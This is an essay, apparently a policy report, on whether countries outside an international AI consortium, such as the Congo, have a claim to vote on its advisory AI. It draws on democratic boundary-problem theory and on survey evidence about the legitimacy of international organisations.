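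China and the United States both want the Congo's cobalt and copper, so it is in a stronger position than most countries without compute. Suppose the two powers each ran an advisory AI, and WAICO's members could vote on China's. If the Congo joined as the thirty-ninth member, it would need 14 votes to block the cobalt recipe, which it could get with the 13 African signatories. Zambia, which also mines cobalt, and Indonesia would have their own reasons to help.

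The American advisor could still find the same recipe. If each advisor independently had a 50 per cent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 75 per cent. Blocking the Chinese advisor completely would lower that to 50 per cent, so the Congo would need a say over both to be safe. Competition makes this harder, because each owner could argue that delaying the recipe would only let the other publish first.

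States between the two powers also cannot count on the rivalry lasting. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a wide-ranging declaration. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, a Turkish reporter then asked whether regular talks among the three would leave other countries out, and the spokesman replied that China considers all countries equal, whatever their size. If Washington and Beijing agreed on common limits for advanced AI, as the halt agreement described earlier would require, a smaller state could no longer get better terms from one by threatening to turn to the other.

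The Congo would therefore do well to ask for written terms while the United States and China both still want its minerals. It could start with its partnership with Washington and its contracts with Chinese mining companies. It could ask both governments to promise six months' notice before publishing a substitute for a Congolese export, a promise that would be easier to get than a vote.

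## Who has a claim to a vote: those affected and those bound

The Congo can bargain for notice because the United States and China want its minerals. A country with nothing to bargain with would have to show that the consortium owed it a vote. Political philosophers have proposed two main tests. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey a decision should have a say. The Congo could lose a market because of a recipe for a cobalt substitute without having to obey anyone, so it would have a claim to a say under the first principle but not the second.

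### The boundary problem

Philosophers have long discussed how a people should make decisions, but few have explained who belongs to it. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained about this in 1970, and in 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan named the question of who belongs the boundary problem.

Suppose the consortium's nine founders vote on whether to admit the Congo. Somebody must already have chosen the nine. If a larger group chose them by vote, somebody must have chosen that group, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that no group can settle its own membership democratically. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) adds that drawing a boundary exercises power over the people outside it. If the nine reject the Congo, it must live with a decision that only the nine voted on.

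Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, answers Whelan by distinguishing democracy as a method of decision from democracy as an ideal. The method can't start without a list of voters, but the ideal can still give reasons to think that a list is wrong. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, supports this with examples from history. If democracy required nothing of the list, a country that gave the vote to one person in a thousand would be as democratic as one where every adult could vote, and the women and workers who demanded the vote in the name of democracy would have been mistaken.

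### From those affected to everyone

Dahl's version of the all-affected principle gives people a right to take part in any government whose decisions affect them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle is incoherent if it covers only those a decision actually affects, and *Democratically Binding* restates his conclusion.

If a claim to a vote depends on being affected by the result, nobody can know who should vote until the vote is over. In the cobalt decision, the Congo loses income if the members vote to publish the recipe, so it should have had a vote. If they keep it secret, nothing changes for the Congo, so it had no claim to one. Giving the Congo a vote might also change the result, which would remove the reason for giving it one.

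Goodin would give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so he ends up with a single world democracy in which everyone may vote on everything. He concedes that existing states and language barriers may make this impossible, and that it may be undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

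He does not mind including too many people, because he argues that voters with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. Random votes do cancel out on average, but they can still change the result of a single vote. If the 11 states affected by a decision voted 8 to 3 to delay a recipe and the other 182 UN members tossed coins, the coin-tossers would overturn the delay about 36 per cent of the time.

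*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's wide reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose. This is a serious problem when deciding where the border between France and Germany should be. It matters less for an advisor that could take questions on any subject, since those questions could affect everyone. But Goodin's reading gives Tuvalu the same claim as the Congo on questions about cobalt, so it can't help a consortium decide whose objections should count for more.

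### The rejected suitors

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will deeply affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds cases from public life. Job candidates do not sit on the committee that chooses between them, and employees of firms bidding for a government contract do not help award it.

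Cobalt buyers could say they are in the woman's position. A carmaker that switches to another metal may hurt Congolese miners, but it does not owe them a vote, and markets could hardly work if it did. If a chemist at a private company published the same recipe, nobody would expect the company to ask the Congolese government first. This is a strong objection to a Congolese vote on cobalt in particular, but a weaker one to a vote on the advisor's general rules, because governments would run the advisor and its answers could change the prospects of many countries at once.

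Miller thinks that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand only that decision-makers consider those interests fairly. That is enough for job candidates because the hiring committee is supposed to be impartial. A consortium whose members buy cobalt would be more like a committee made up of the other applicants, so its promise of fair consideration could be trusted much less.

Supporters of the all-affected principle can also restrict the interests that count. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases inclusion on "essential interests in self-development and self-determination". The suitors then have no claim, since nobody has an essential interest in marrying a particular person. The Congolese might have a claim if the loss of mining revenue closed schools and clinics, though a government could also close them for other reasons.

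### Miller's case for bounded peoples

Miller instead asks which groups can govern themselves well. He looks for political equality, where members have an equal chance to influence decisions, and solidarity, where members accept decisions they dislike because the others do the same. A stable group that decides many questions together can achieve equality over time, because people who lose one vote win others, unless the same majority always wins. He concludes that voters should have interlocking interests, which are most likely within existing states.

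An advisor's board could easily fail Miller's test. Whenever someone asked for a substitute for a raw material, the countries that sell it would be at odds with the countries that buy it, and the buyers would nearly always have more votes. He warns that giving an excluded minority the vote may change nothing, and might even harden the majority against it.

His alternative is to limit what a body may decide. Oxford's city council runs rubbish collection but not hospitals, and few people call that undemocratic. A consortium's charter could forbid it to publish a substitute for a country's main export until the two had reached an agreement. The Congo would then negotiate as one of two parties, which might do more for it than one vote in 193. But every exporting country would want the same protection, and the charter would need a time limit on negotiations, as it would for delays under a parity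 board.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Another way to repair the all-affected principle is to give people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They think equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. The rule also explains why towns run their own affairs and why people choose their own religion. But it does not fully justify giving the suitors no say in whom the woman marries, since they do have something at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have to say that her stake is far larger, or that a wish to marry someone who is unwilling should not count.

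They support the proposal with a theorem. Suppose people choose between two options, everyone votes for the option that serves them better, and each vote is weighted by how much the choice affects that person's welfare. The option with the greater total benefit then always wins, because the votes for each side add up to what that side would gain. The weights can also count a loss to a poor person more heavily than the same loss to a rich one.

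For example, suppose the cobalt substitute saved the rest of the world $4.3 billion a year, the same amount the Congo lost. With one vote per person, the other 8.2 billion people would easily outvote 112.8 million Congolese. If votes were proportional to the dollars gained or lost, the two sides would tie. If each dollar also counted in inverse proportion to a person's income, the Congolese would win by roughly 20 to 1, because output per person is about $790 in the Congo and about $15,400 elsewhere. Publication would then win only if it saved the rest of the world more than about $86 billion a year. That is several times the value of all the cobalt mined in a year, so most of the benefit would have to come from things like wider use of batteries. The calculation is rough because it treats everyone within each group as equally rich and equally exposed.

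Each choice between two options needs its own voting weights. The Congo would have a large stake in whether the recipe was published now or in six months, while other countries would lose little by waiting. The Congo would have almost no stake in whether the recipe appeared in a journal or on a website. It could therefore have a great deal of power over a delay and hardly any over the advisor's other business.

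Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, a state could also claim votes for the money it had at risk in the advisor. They cite shareholders' votes as an existing example of proportionality, and a state that had put in $100 billion would have a lot to lose from bad management. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give no extra votes for expertise, such as a better understanding of AI, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. Experts can have more influence by persuading the voters.

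One objection is that if officials could measure stakes this well, they would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that officials may know how much a choice matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This reply does not help much with cobalt, since everyone can guess how the Congo would vote. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that people have an interest in running their own lives, which even an accurate calculation by officials cannot satisfy.

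The harder problem is who would measure the stakes. The Congo would have a reason to exaggerate its losses, and battery makers to exaggerate their savings. Philosophers also disagree about the formula. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) criticises Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights and proposes a different proportional rule. On a small board, a vote can also have weight but no power, as Luxembourg's did in the early European Community. Brighouse and Fleurbaey know this and still prefer weights, partly because the difference shrinks in large electorates, but a board of 20 governments is not a large electorate.

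### Who counts as bound

Dahl also gave an early version of the all-subjected principle in 1989, when he wrote that an association's voters should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. Miller finds this principle more convincing than the all-affected principle in most cases, because people who must obey a government risk domination by it, and a vote gives them some protection.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person subject to a decision. It could be a legal duty to obey it, or exposure to force for disobeying. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, notes that the many formulations of the all-subjected principle in the literature often amount to different principles.

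Abizadeh argues that a democracy must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, for instance through fences, detention and deportation. By justification he means actual participation, so he thinks even fair laws made by an enlightened autocrat would lack democratic legitimacy. He concludes that foreigners must have a say in deciding how a state controls its borders.

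In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), Miller replied that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from coercing them. In his example, Jane tells Peter she won't come to dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. Peter can go anywhere else, so she has not coerced him. Abizadeh changed the example in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) so that Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up. Peter can still choose any other restaurant, but Jane is now plainly coercing him. For Abizadeh, a threat is coercive if it involves physical force or leaves the person too few worthwhile options.

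*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. Goodin, by contrast, points out that many states treat terrorism and drug trafficking as crimes wherever they happen, so nearly everyone is subject to the laws of several foreign countries. Miller answers that a law most foreigners have never heard of doesn't shape their lives, and that states should make fewer such laws instead of giving the world a vote on them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the best account of subjection has serious difficulties, and suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

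### The recipe and the training ban

Publishing a cobalt recipe would not bind the Congo on any of these accounts. The recipe contains no order or threat, and the Congo could go on mining and selling whatever people would buy. The Congo's claim to a vote on the recipe therefore rests on the all-affected principle alone and is open to all the objections above.

A ban on training AI models is different, whether members enforce it by cutting off trade in AI, as in Forethought's 2026 plan, or by attacking data centres, as the draft halt treaty allows.

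| Test | Cobalt recipe | Training ban enforced through trade | Training ban enforced by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells them what not to do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threatens physical force | No | No | Yes, as a last resort |
| Threatens to leave them too few options | No, since it makes no threat | Yes, if nobody else sells comparable AI | Probably |

The members could reply that refusing to trade is like declining a dinner invitation, since no country has a right to their chips. This is a fair answer while there are other suppliers, but not if the project is the only source of an AI that does most work better than people, because a country without it might be unable to compete in any industry. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, similarly argue that weak states hardly join the World Trade Organization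 voluntarily, because they would lose too much by staying out.

The same pressure weakens another defence of unequal agreements. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of fair negotiations among states. Lefkowitz sees its advantage over global democracy as each state's freedom to stay out of an agreement. A state with little to gain can decline, but that freedom is worth much less if the state would lose its trade in AI by declining.

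It is less clear whether the ban would bind a country that could not break it. At the plan's limit, one training run would occupy about 31,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, and the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion at 2025 prices, more than 1 per cent of the Congo's yearly output. Miller raised a similar case in arguing against Abizadeh. A Scottish landowner threatens to shoot anyone who lands on a remote island. Most people will never want to land there, so Miller doubts that the threat takes away any of their autonomy. Abizadeh answers that a threat still coerces people who have no present wish to do the forbidden thing. If Miller is right, India or Brazil would have a claim to a vote before the Congo did. Abizadeh's view would give all three countries a claim from the first day if the consortium backed the ban with force, or with a trade cut-off that left them too few options.

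Being bound by the ban would give these countries a claim to vote on the ban, but not on the advisor's other business. They could ask for votes on the size of the limit, on who had broken it and on the penalty. The Congo would still have no vote on cobalt under this principle. The two claims are connected, though, because a ban would stop outsiders from building their own advisor and leave them more exposed to the consortium's answers. The founders could avoid the stronger claim by dropping the ban, but then other countries might build a dangerous AI, which the ban is meant to prevent.

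### Governments and the people they speak for

Both principles concern people, but governments would cast a consortium's votes. The Congolese treasury, for example, might accept a payment for allowing the recipe's release, while the miners who lost their jobs received none of the money.

Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, ask what gives an international institution the right to rule. They count an institution as ruling if it makes rules and penalizes those who break them, so a consortium that enforced its rules by cutting off trade would count. They argue that the consent of states is not sufficient, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. They also find the consent of democratic states insufficient, because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. They don't require world democracy, because there is no worldwide public, press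 or political community to sustain it.

They propose a "Complex Standard" instead. Its main parts are:

1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
2. The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that people could not get without it, and broadly follows its own rules and goals.
3. It gives outsiders enough information, including public reasons for its most important policies, to judge it and to challenge its goals and the way it answers for its actions.

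The more of these conditions an institution satisfies, the stronger its claim to rule. An institution that hides information makes outsiders suspicious.

A consortium could meet this standard without giving the Congo a vote. Buchanan and Keohane state that legitimacy does not at present require everyone affected to take part in judging an institution's policies. The Congo's consent might not count anyway, since that depends on whether the country qualifies as a rights-respecting democracy, and the Catholic Church's observers disputed the official result of its 2018 presidential election. But the consortium would owe the Congo a public explanation of why it released the recipe when it did, and it could not keep all its decisions secret because a few would help an attacker.

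*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) criticizes the Complex Standard. The standard is hard to apply, especially to an advisor, because nobody can yet compare the advisor's benefits with those of a differently designed one. A more basic objection follows from Abizadeh's distinction between fair laws and laws that people take part in making. An advisor could give the Congo reasons without giving it a say. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the reasons for including people in a state's decisions also apply to global bodies.

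Buchanan and Keohane would reply that demanding too much discredits useful institutions and makes "the best the enemy of the good". This is persuasive for the IMF or the World Trade Organization, which governments can reform only slowly, but less so for a consortium whose founders have not yet written its charter and could give outsiders votes from the start.

Those votes need not all go to governments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that when people cannot represent themselves, as with young children, whoever is most likely to look after their interests should hold their share of power. They do not extend this to people whose government ignores them, but the same reasoning applies. A Congolese miners' union may be a better trustee for miners than the ministry of finance. Goodin mentions a more ambitious idea, a directly elected second chamber for the UN with seats divided by population.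 A similar chamber for the advisor would give the Congo about 1.4 per cent of the seats, if its government allowed a free election. The founders could start by letting such a chamber vote only on the training ban, where outsiders have the strongest claim.

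## What exclusion costs an institution: the evidence

The founders of a consortium could accept that outsiders deserve a vote and still refuse them one if refusing did the consortium no harm. Supporters of inclusion therefore often add the practical argument that an institution loses legitimacy when it shuts countries out, and then works less well. Legitimacy here means people's belief that an institution has the right to decide, whether or not it really does. Researchers can test this argument, unlike a claim about justice, but they have studied opinions far more than behaviour.

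### Does an equal say raise confidence?

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) compared six possible reasons for trusting an international organisation. In late 2016, YouGov surveyed 5,721 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a short positive description of an organisation, for example that it holds its meetings in public, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. The survey covered the IMF and the UN's work on conflicts and climate change.

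| What the description praised | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect of an equal say was the smallest. When Dellmuth and colleagues analyzed each of the three subjects separately, an equal say had no significant effect on any of them, though real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. A founder could reasonably conclude that quick and open decisions would win more public confidence than equal votes.

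The descriptions were all favourable, however. People usually react more strongly to bad news, so hearing that an organisation shuts countries out might have a larger effect than hearing that it gives them an equal say.

McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, tested both kinds of message in Argentina, Turkey and China in 2019. One group read that the IMF had recently shifted power from rich countries to developing ones, as the reform agreed in 2010 did. Another read that rich countries hold significantly more power in the fund. A control group read only what the IMF does. The researchers then asked whether Argentina should continue its IMF programme, whether Turkey should seek the fund's help, and whether China should support the fund's role in the world economy.

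| | Argentina | Turkey | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,693 | 1,840 | 2,191 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Told of the reform, compared with control group | +0.02 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Told of rich countries' power, compared with control group | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Telling respondents about the reform significantly raised support for the IMF in Turkey and China. Telling them about rich countries' power lowered it slightly in every country, but never by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because many already assumed that rich countries ran the IMF. The gap between the two messages was 4 to 5 per cent of the scale in Turkey and China. That is small compared with the IMF's unpopularity in Turkey, where more than half the control group strongly opposed asking for its help. The Chinese respondents were online volunteers, so they may not be typical of the country.

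Respondents who learned of the reform thought the IMF treated borrowers more fairly, but they showed little sign of expecting better loan terms. *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (2024) reports that the researchers later added South Africa and found the same link with fairness.

In these experiments, a change in who holds power affected opinion more than a reminder of who already holds it. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found something similar for climate policy. Excluding civil society lowered public support, and changing an existing practice had a stronger effect than the practice itself. Gampfer suggests in a summary of the work, *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (2013), that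 governments could build support for ambitious climate policies by involving civil society more.

A consortium's founders might therefore lose less goodwill by never offering the Democratic Republic of the Congo a seat than by offering one and taking it back. That gives them a reason to start small and to keep any promise they make. They should be more careful about including companies. Bernauer and Gampfer found that people wanted environmental groups and scientific institutions included, but not business, so a board with Microsoft on it and no African state might be especially unpopular.

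Founders might also win some approval without sharing votes. Steinberg and McDowell (2024), in *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, examine whether having Black people in leadership posts affects how legitimate people think an organisation is. If it does, appointing a Congolese director of the advisor's staff might improve its reputation in Kinshasa, although the Congo would still have no say in its advice on cobalt.

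### Fair rules or a bigger share

Governments that demand more votes in an institution often say it will lose legitimacy otherwise. Tallberg and Verhaegen tested this in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, using a survey of 722 politicians, officials, business leaders, academics, journalists and campaigners in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States between 2017 and 2019. If a country's formal position drove its elite's opinions, confidence in each institution should have been highest in the countries best represented in it. This pattern held well for the International Criminal Court, moderately for the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the UN climate convention, and poorly for the Security Council, the G20 and the World Trade Organization.

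Tallberg and Verhaegen also compared each person's estimate of their country's influence in three of these bodies with their confidence in them, and found no sign that one shaped the other. Satisfaction with an institution's democracy, effectiveness and fairness predicted confidence much better. But the study was observational, and satisfaction with an institution may be nearly the same attitude as confidence in it. For example, a Brazilian diplomat who thinks the IMF's votes are unfair would also count as dissatisfied with its fairness. The result is good evidence that elites do not judge an institution simply by their own country's influence in it, but weak evidence that they don't care how it divides votes.

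Ordinary people do seem to care how much influence their own country has. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, reports a conjoint experiment in which respondents chose between imaginary versions of the UN. These differed in several features at once, and the researchers worked out from many such choices how much each feature mattered. The nine features included how to divide votes between countries, who holds a veto and how many votes a decision needs. Preferences depended partly on whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence.

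Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* reports on a 2019 online survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. The least popular option in every country was to make UN decisions binding only on states that accept them. Many respondents wanted a second chamber of directly elected representatives. People in China, Russia and the United States tended to favour keeping their own governments' vetoes, while people in the other three countries were less keen, according to Democracy Without Borders' *International survey*. Both groups supported extending the veto to other important countries.

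None of the six countries is in Africa or among the world's poorest. A separate survey on world government, reported by Democracy Without Borders, did include Kenya and Egypt. In those two countries, India, Indonesia and three others, 75 to 82 per cent of respondents supported the idea. Support was lowest, at 45 per cent, in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Neither survey asked about joint ownership of an AI, and people who want a share in world government might still deal with a body that offers them none.

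### From opinion to action

Public opinion can hurt an organisation directly, through protests or boycotts, or indirectly, by pushing governments to withhold money and powers. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, describe examples of both. Demonstrators disrupted the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in 1999, and the EU and the United States shelved a trade agreement in 2016 after intense opposition in Europe. But they also describe the opposing view, that citizens take little interest in these organisations and have few ways to punish them. One large study they review found that attacks on an organisation's legitimacy were sometimes associated with lower capacity and sometimes with higher capacity.

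Public support for a consortium might be most useful in the United States, because American voters elect the Congress that approves the money. Congolese voters would have no representative in the consortium. Brutger's *At What Cost?* reports a survey experiment in which American liberals disliked US dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair. Conservatives were more likely to welcome US influence. A consortium that the United States controlled with 52 per cent of the votes could therefore gain support from one party and lose it from the other.

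States also often obey rules they had no part in writing. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 and 2001 the task force put 23 countries and territories on a public blacklist, none of them members. Banks become wary of customers in listed countries. All 23 tightened their rules, and by October 2006 the task force had taken them off the list. In October 2022 it placed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another non-member, under increased monitoring. These governments complied because losing access to international banking would have cost them more than following the rules did.

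Weak states also keep paying into institutions that give them few votes. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), a poor country would have to contribute 26 per cent of its GDP to match the IMF votes of a rich country that contributes 1 per cent. Poorer countries also often contribute a larger share of their income. Their contributions are weak evidence that they approve of the IMF's voting rules, since they may need its loans either way.

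Some evidence points the other way. Between 1950 and 2011, countries were more likely to ratify environmental treaties that gave non-governmental groups more access to their meetings. This evidence is about what countries did rather than opinions, but it concerns access for non-governmental groups, not votes for states. Governments may also have opened the meetings of treaties they already liked.

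Indonesia had a vote at the WHO but little share in the benefits of its work. In 2007 it withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO members adopted rules under which companies that receive samples give something back, such as vaccines or money. Indonesia had leverage because other countries wanted the samples to prepare for a pandemic and could not easily get them elsewhere.

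Weak states sometimes bargain for protection instead of votes before they join an international organisation. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that safeguards such as vetoes and exit clauses are more likely when members differ more in power. Exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of founding treaties that require unanimity, where each member can already block decisions, and in 57 per cent of those that use majority voting with one vote per state. A consortium might attract small states by letting them leave without penalty, even if their votes could never change a result.

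### Who builds a rival

Dissatisfied states can also try to replace an institution. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe coalitions that threaten to leave, press for change from inside and create alternatives, often all at once. They may move an issue to an existing body that suits them better or found a new one. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, distinguish those who object to an institution's political order from those who dislike only some of its policies. Exclusion from voting is a complaint about the political order, so the founders could not settle it just by giving a better answer on a single issue such as cobalt.

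The states that have built rival institutions have mostly been strong. China had the capital for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Soviet Union had the satellites for Intersputnik. Germany, Denmark and Spain, which led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, already belonged to the older International Energy Agency. Malaysia campaigned against the Antarctic Treaty for two decades and then joined it. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) attributes the recent pressure on international organisations to populism, the Trump presidency and emerging powers.

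Poorer countries have succeeded when they controlled something richer countries needed. In 1960 Western oil companies cut the price used to calculate their taxes to exporting countries, without those countries' agreement. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC that September, and in the 1970s exporters took control of prices. This took more than a decade, even though they held much of the world's traded oil. A consortium with a superhuman advisor might not give its critics that much time.

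### What an advisor would need from outsiders

Nobody has built a shared advisory AI, so the evidence on exclusion comes from other institutions. That evidence probably overstates how much exclusion would harm the AI's owners. A health agency cannot vaccinate people in a country that refuses to let it in, but an advisory AI could answer its owners' questions without help from excluded countries. The owners would still need several things from other countries.

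Chip production depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. An advisor could keep running on the chips it already had, but if its consortium received no new ones, the consortium's share of world compute would fall by more than two thirds in a year at the recent rate of growth. The founders would therefore have good reason to admit these suppliers. Forethought's plan admits the Netherlands and South Korea, but not Taiwan.

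Minerals give more countries some leverage, but it works slowly. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, which some chips contain. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, but American spending on AI kept growing. The Congo's cobalt restrictions more than doubled the world price in 2025, but they hurt battery makers much more than data centres. Copper would matter more to the consortium because data centres and power lines need a lot of it, but Chile and Peru could replace some of the Congo's supply.

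Outsiders could also refuse to buy the advisor's services. If spending were proportional to national output, the consortium would lose 3 to 4 per cent of its sales if India refused and about 3 per cent if all of Africa did, and neither refusal would stop the advisor from working.

Theft of the advisor's weights is a greater danger, because one success could end the owners' control. Suppose an outside government values the advisor at 100 points, a theft attempt would succeed half the time, and the government will try only if it expects to gain more than 20 points. With no access, it expects to gain 50 points, so it tries. If the consortium already gives it answers worth 70 points, a theft adds only 30 and the expected gain is 15, so it doesn't. But if it sees an even chance that the consortium will cut off the answers, its access is worth only 35 points, the expected gain from theft rises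 to 32.5, and it tries. In this example, access prevents theft only if the outsider can rely on it, and a vote on changes to the rules would be one way to make it reliable.

The history of the atomic bomb supports only part of this reasoning. The United States and Britain kept the Soviet Union out of the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies obtained the design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important spies, had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, so sharing the project with an ally also gave Soviet intelligence access to it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan allowed no veto over punishments for violations. Offering an outsider membership does not remove its motive for theft if it distrusts the terms.

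The consortium would need the widest cooperation if it also banned others from training powerful models. Such a ban could fail if one country let a forbidden project use its territory. Smugglers already evade controls on chip exports. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 21 training runs a year at Forethought's proposed limit. The consortium would want customs officers in Malaysia to stop smuggled chips, and governments everywhere to report unusual data centres.

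Even a country without compute could offer that kind of help. The Congo River at Inga has some of the world's largest undeveloped hydropower potential, and a company evading the ban might offer to build dams and data centres there. The Congo could ask for a vote on the ban in return for refusing the offer. The consortium might threaten sanctions, which worked for the money-laundering task force, but they would be less of a threat to a government that had already lost its cobalt income.
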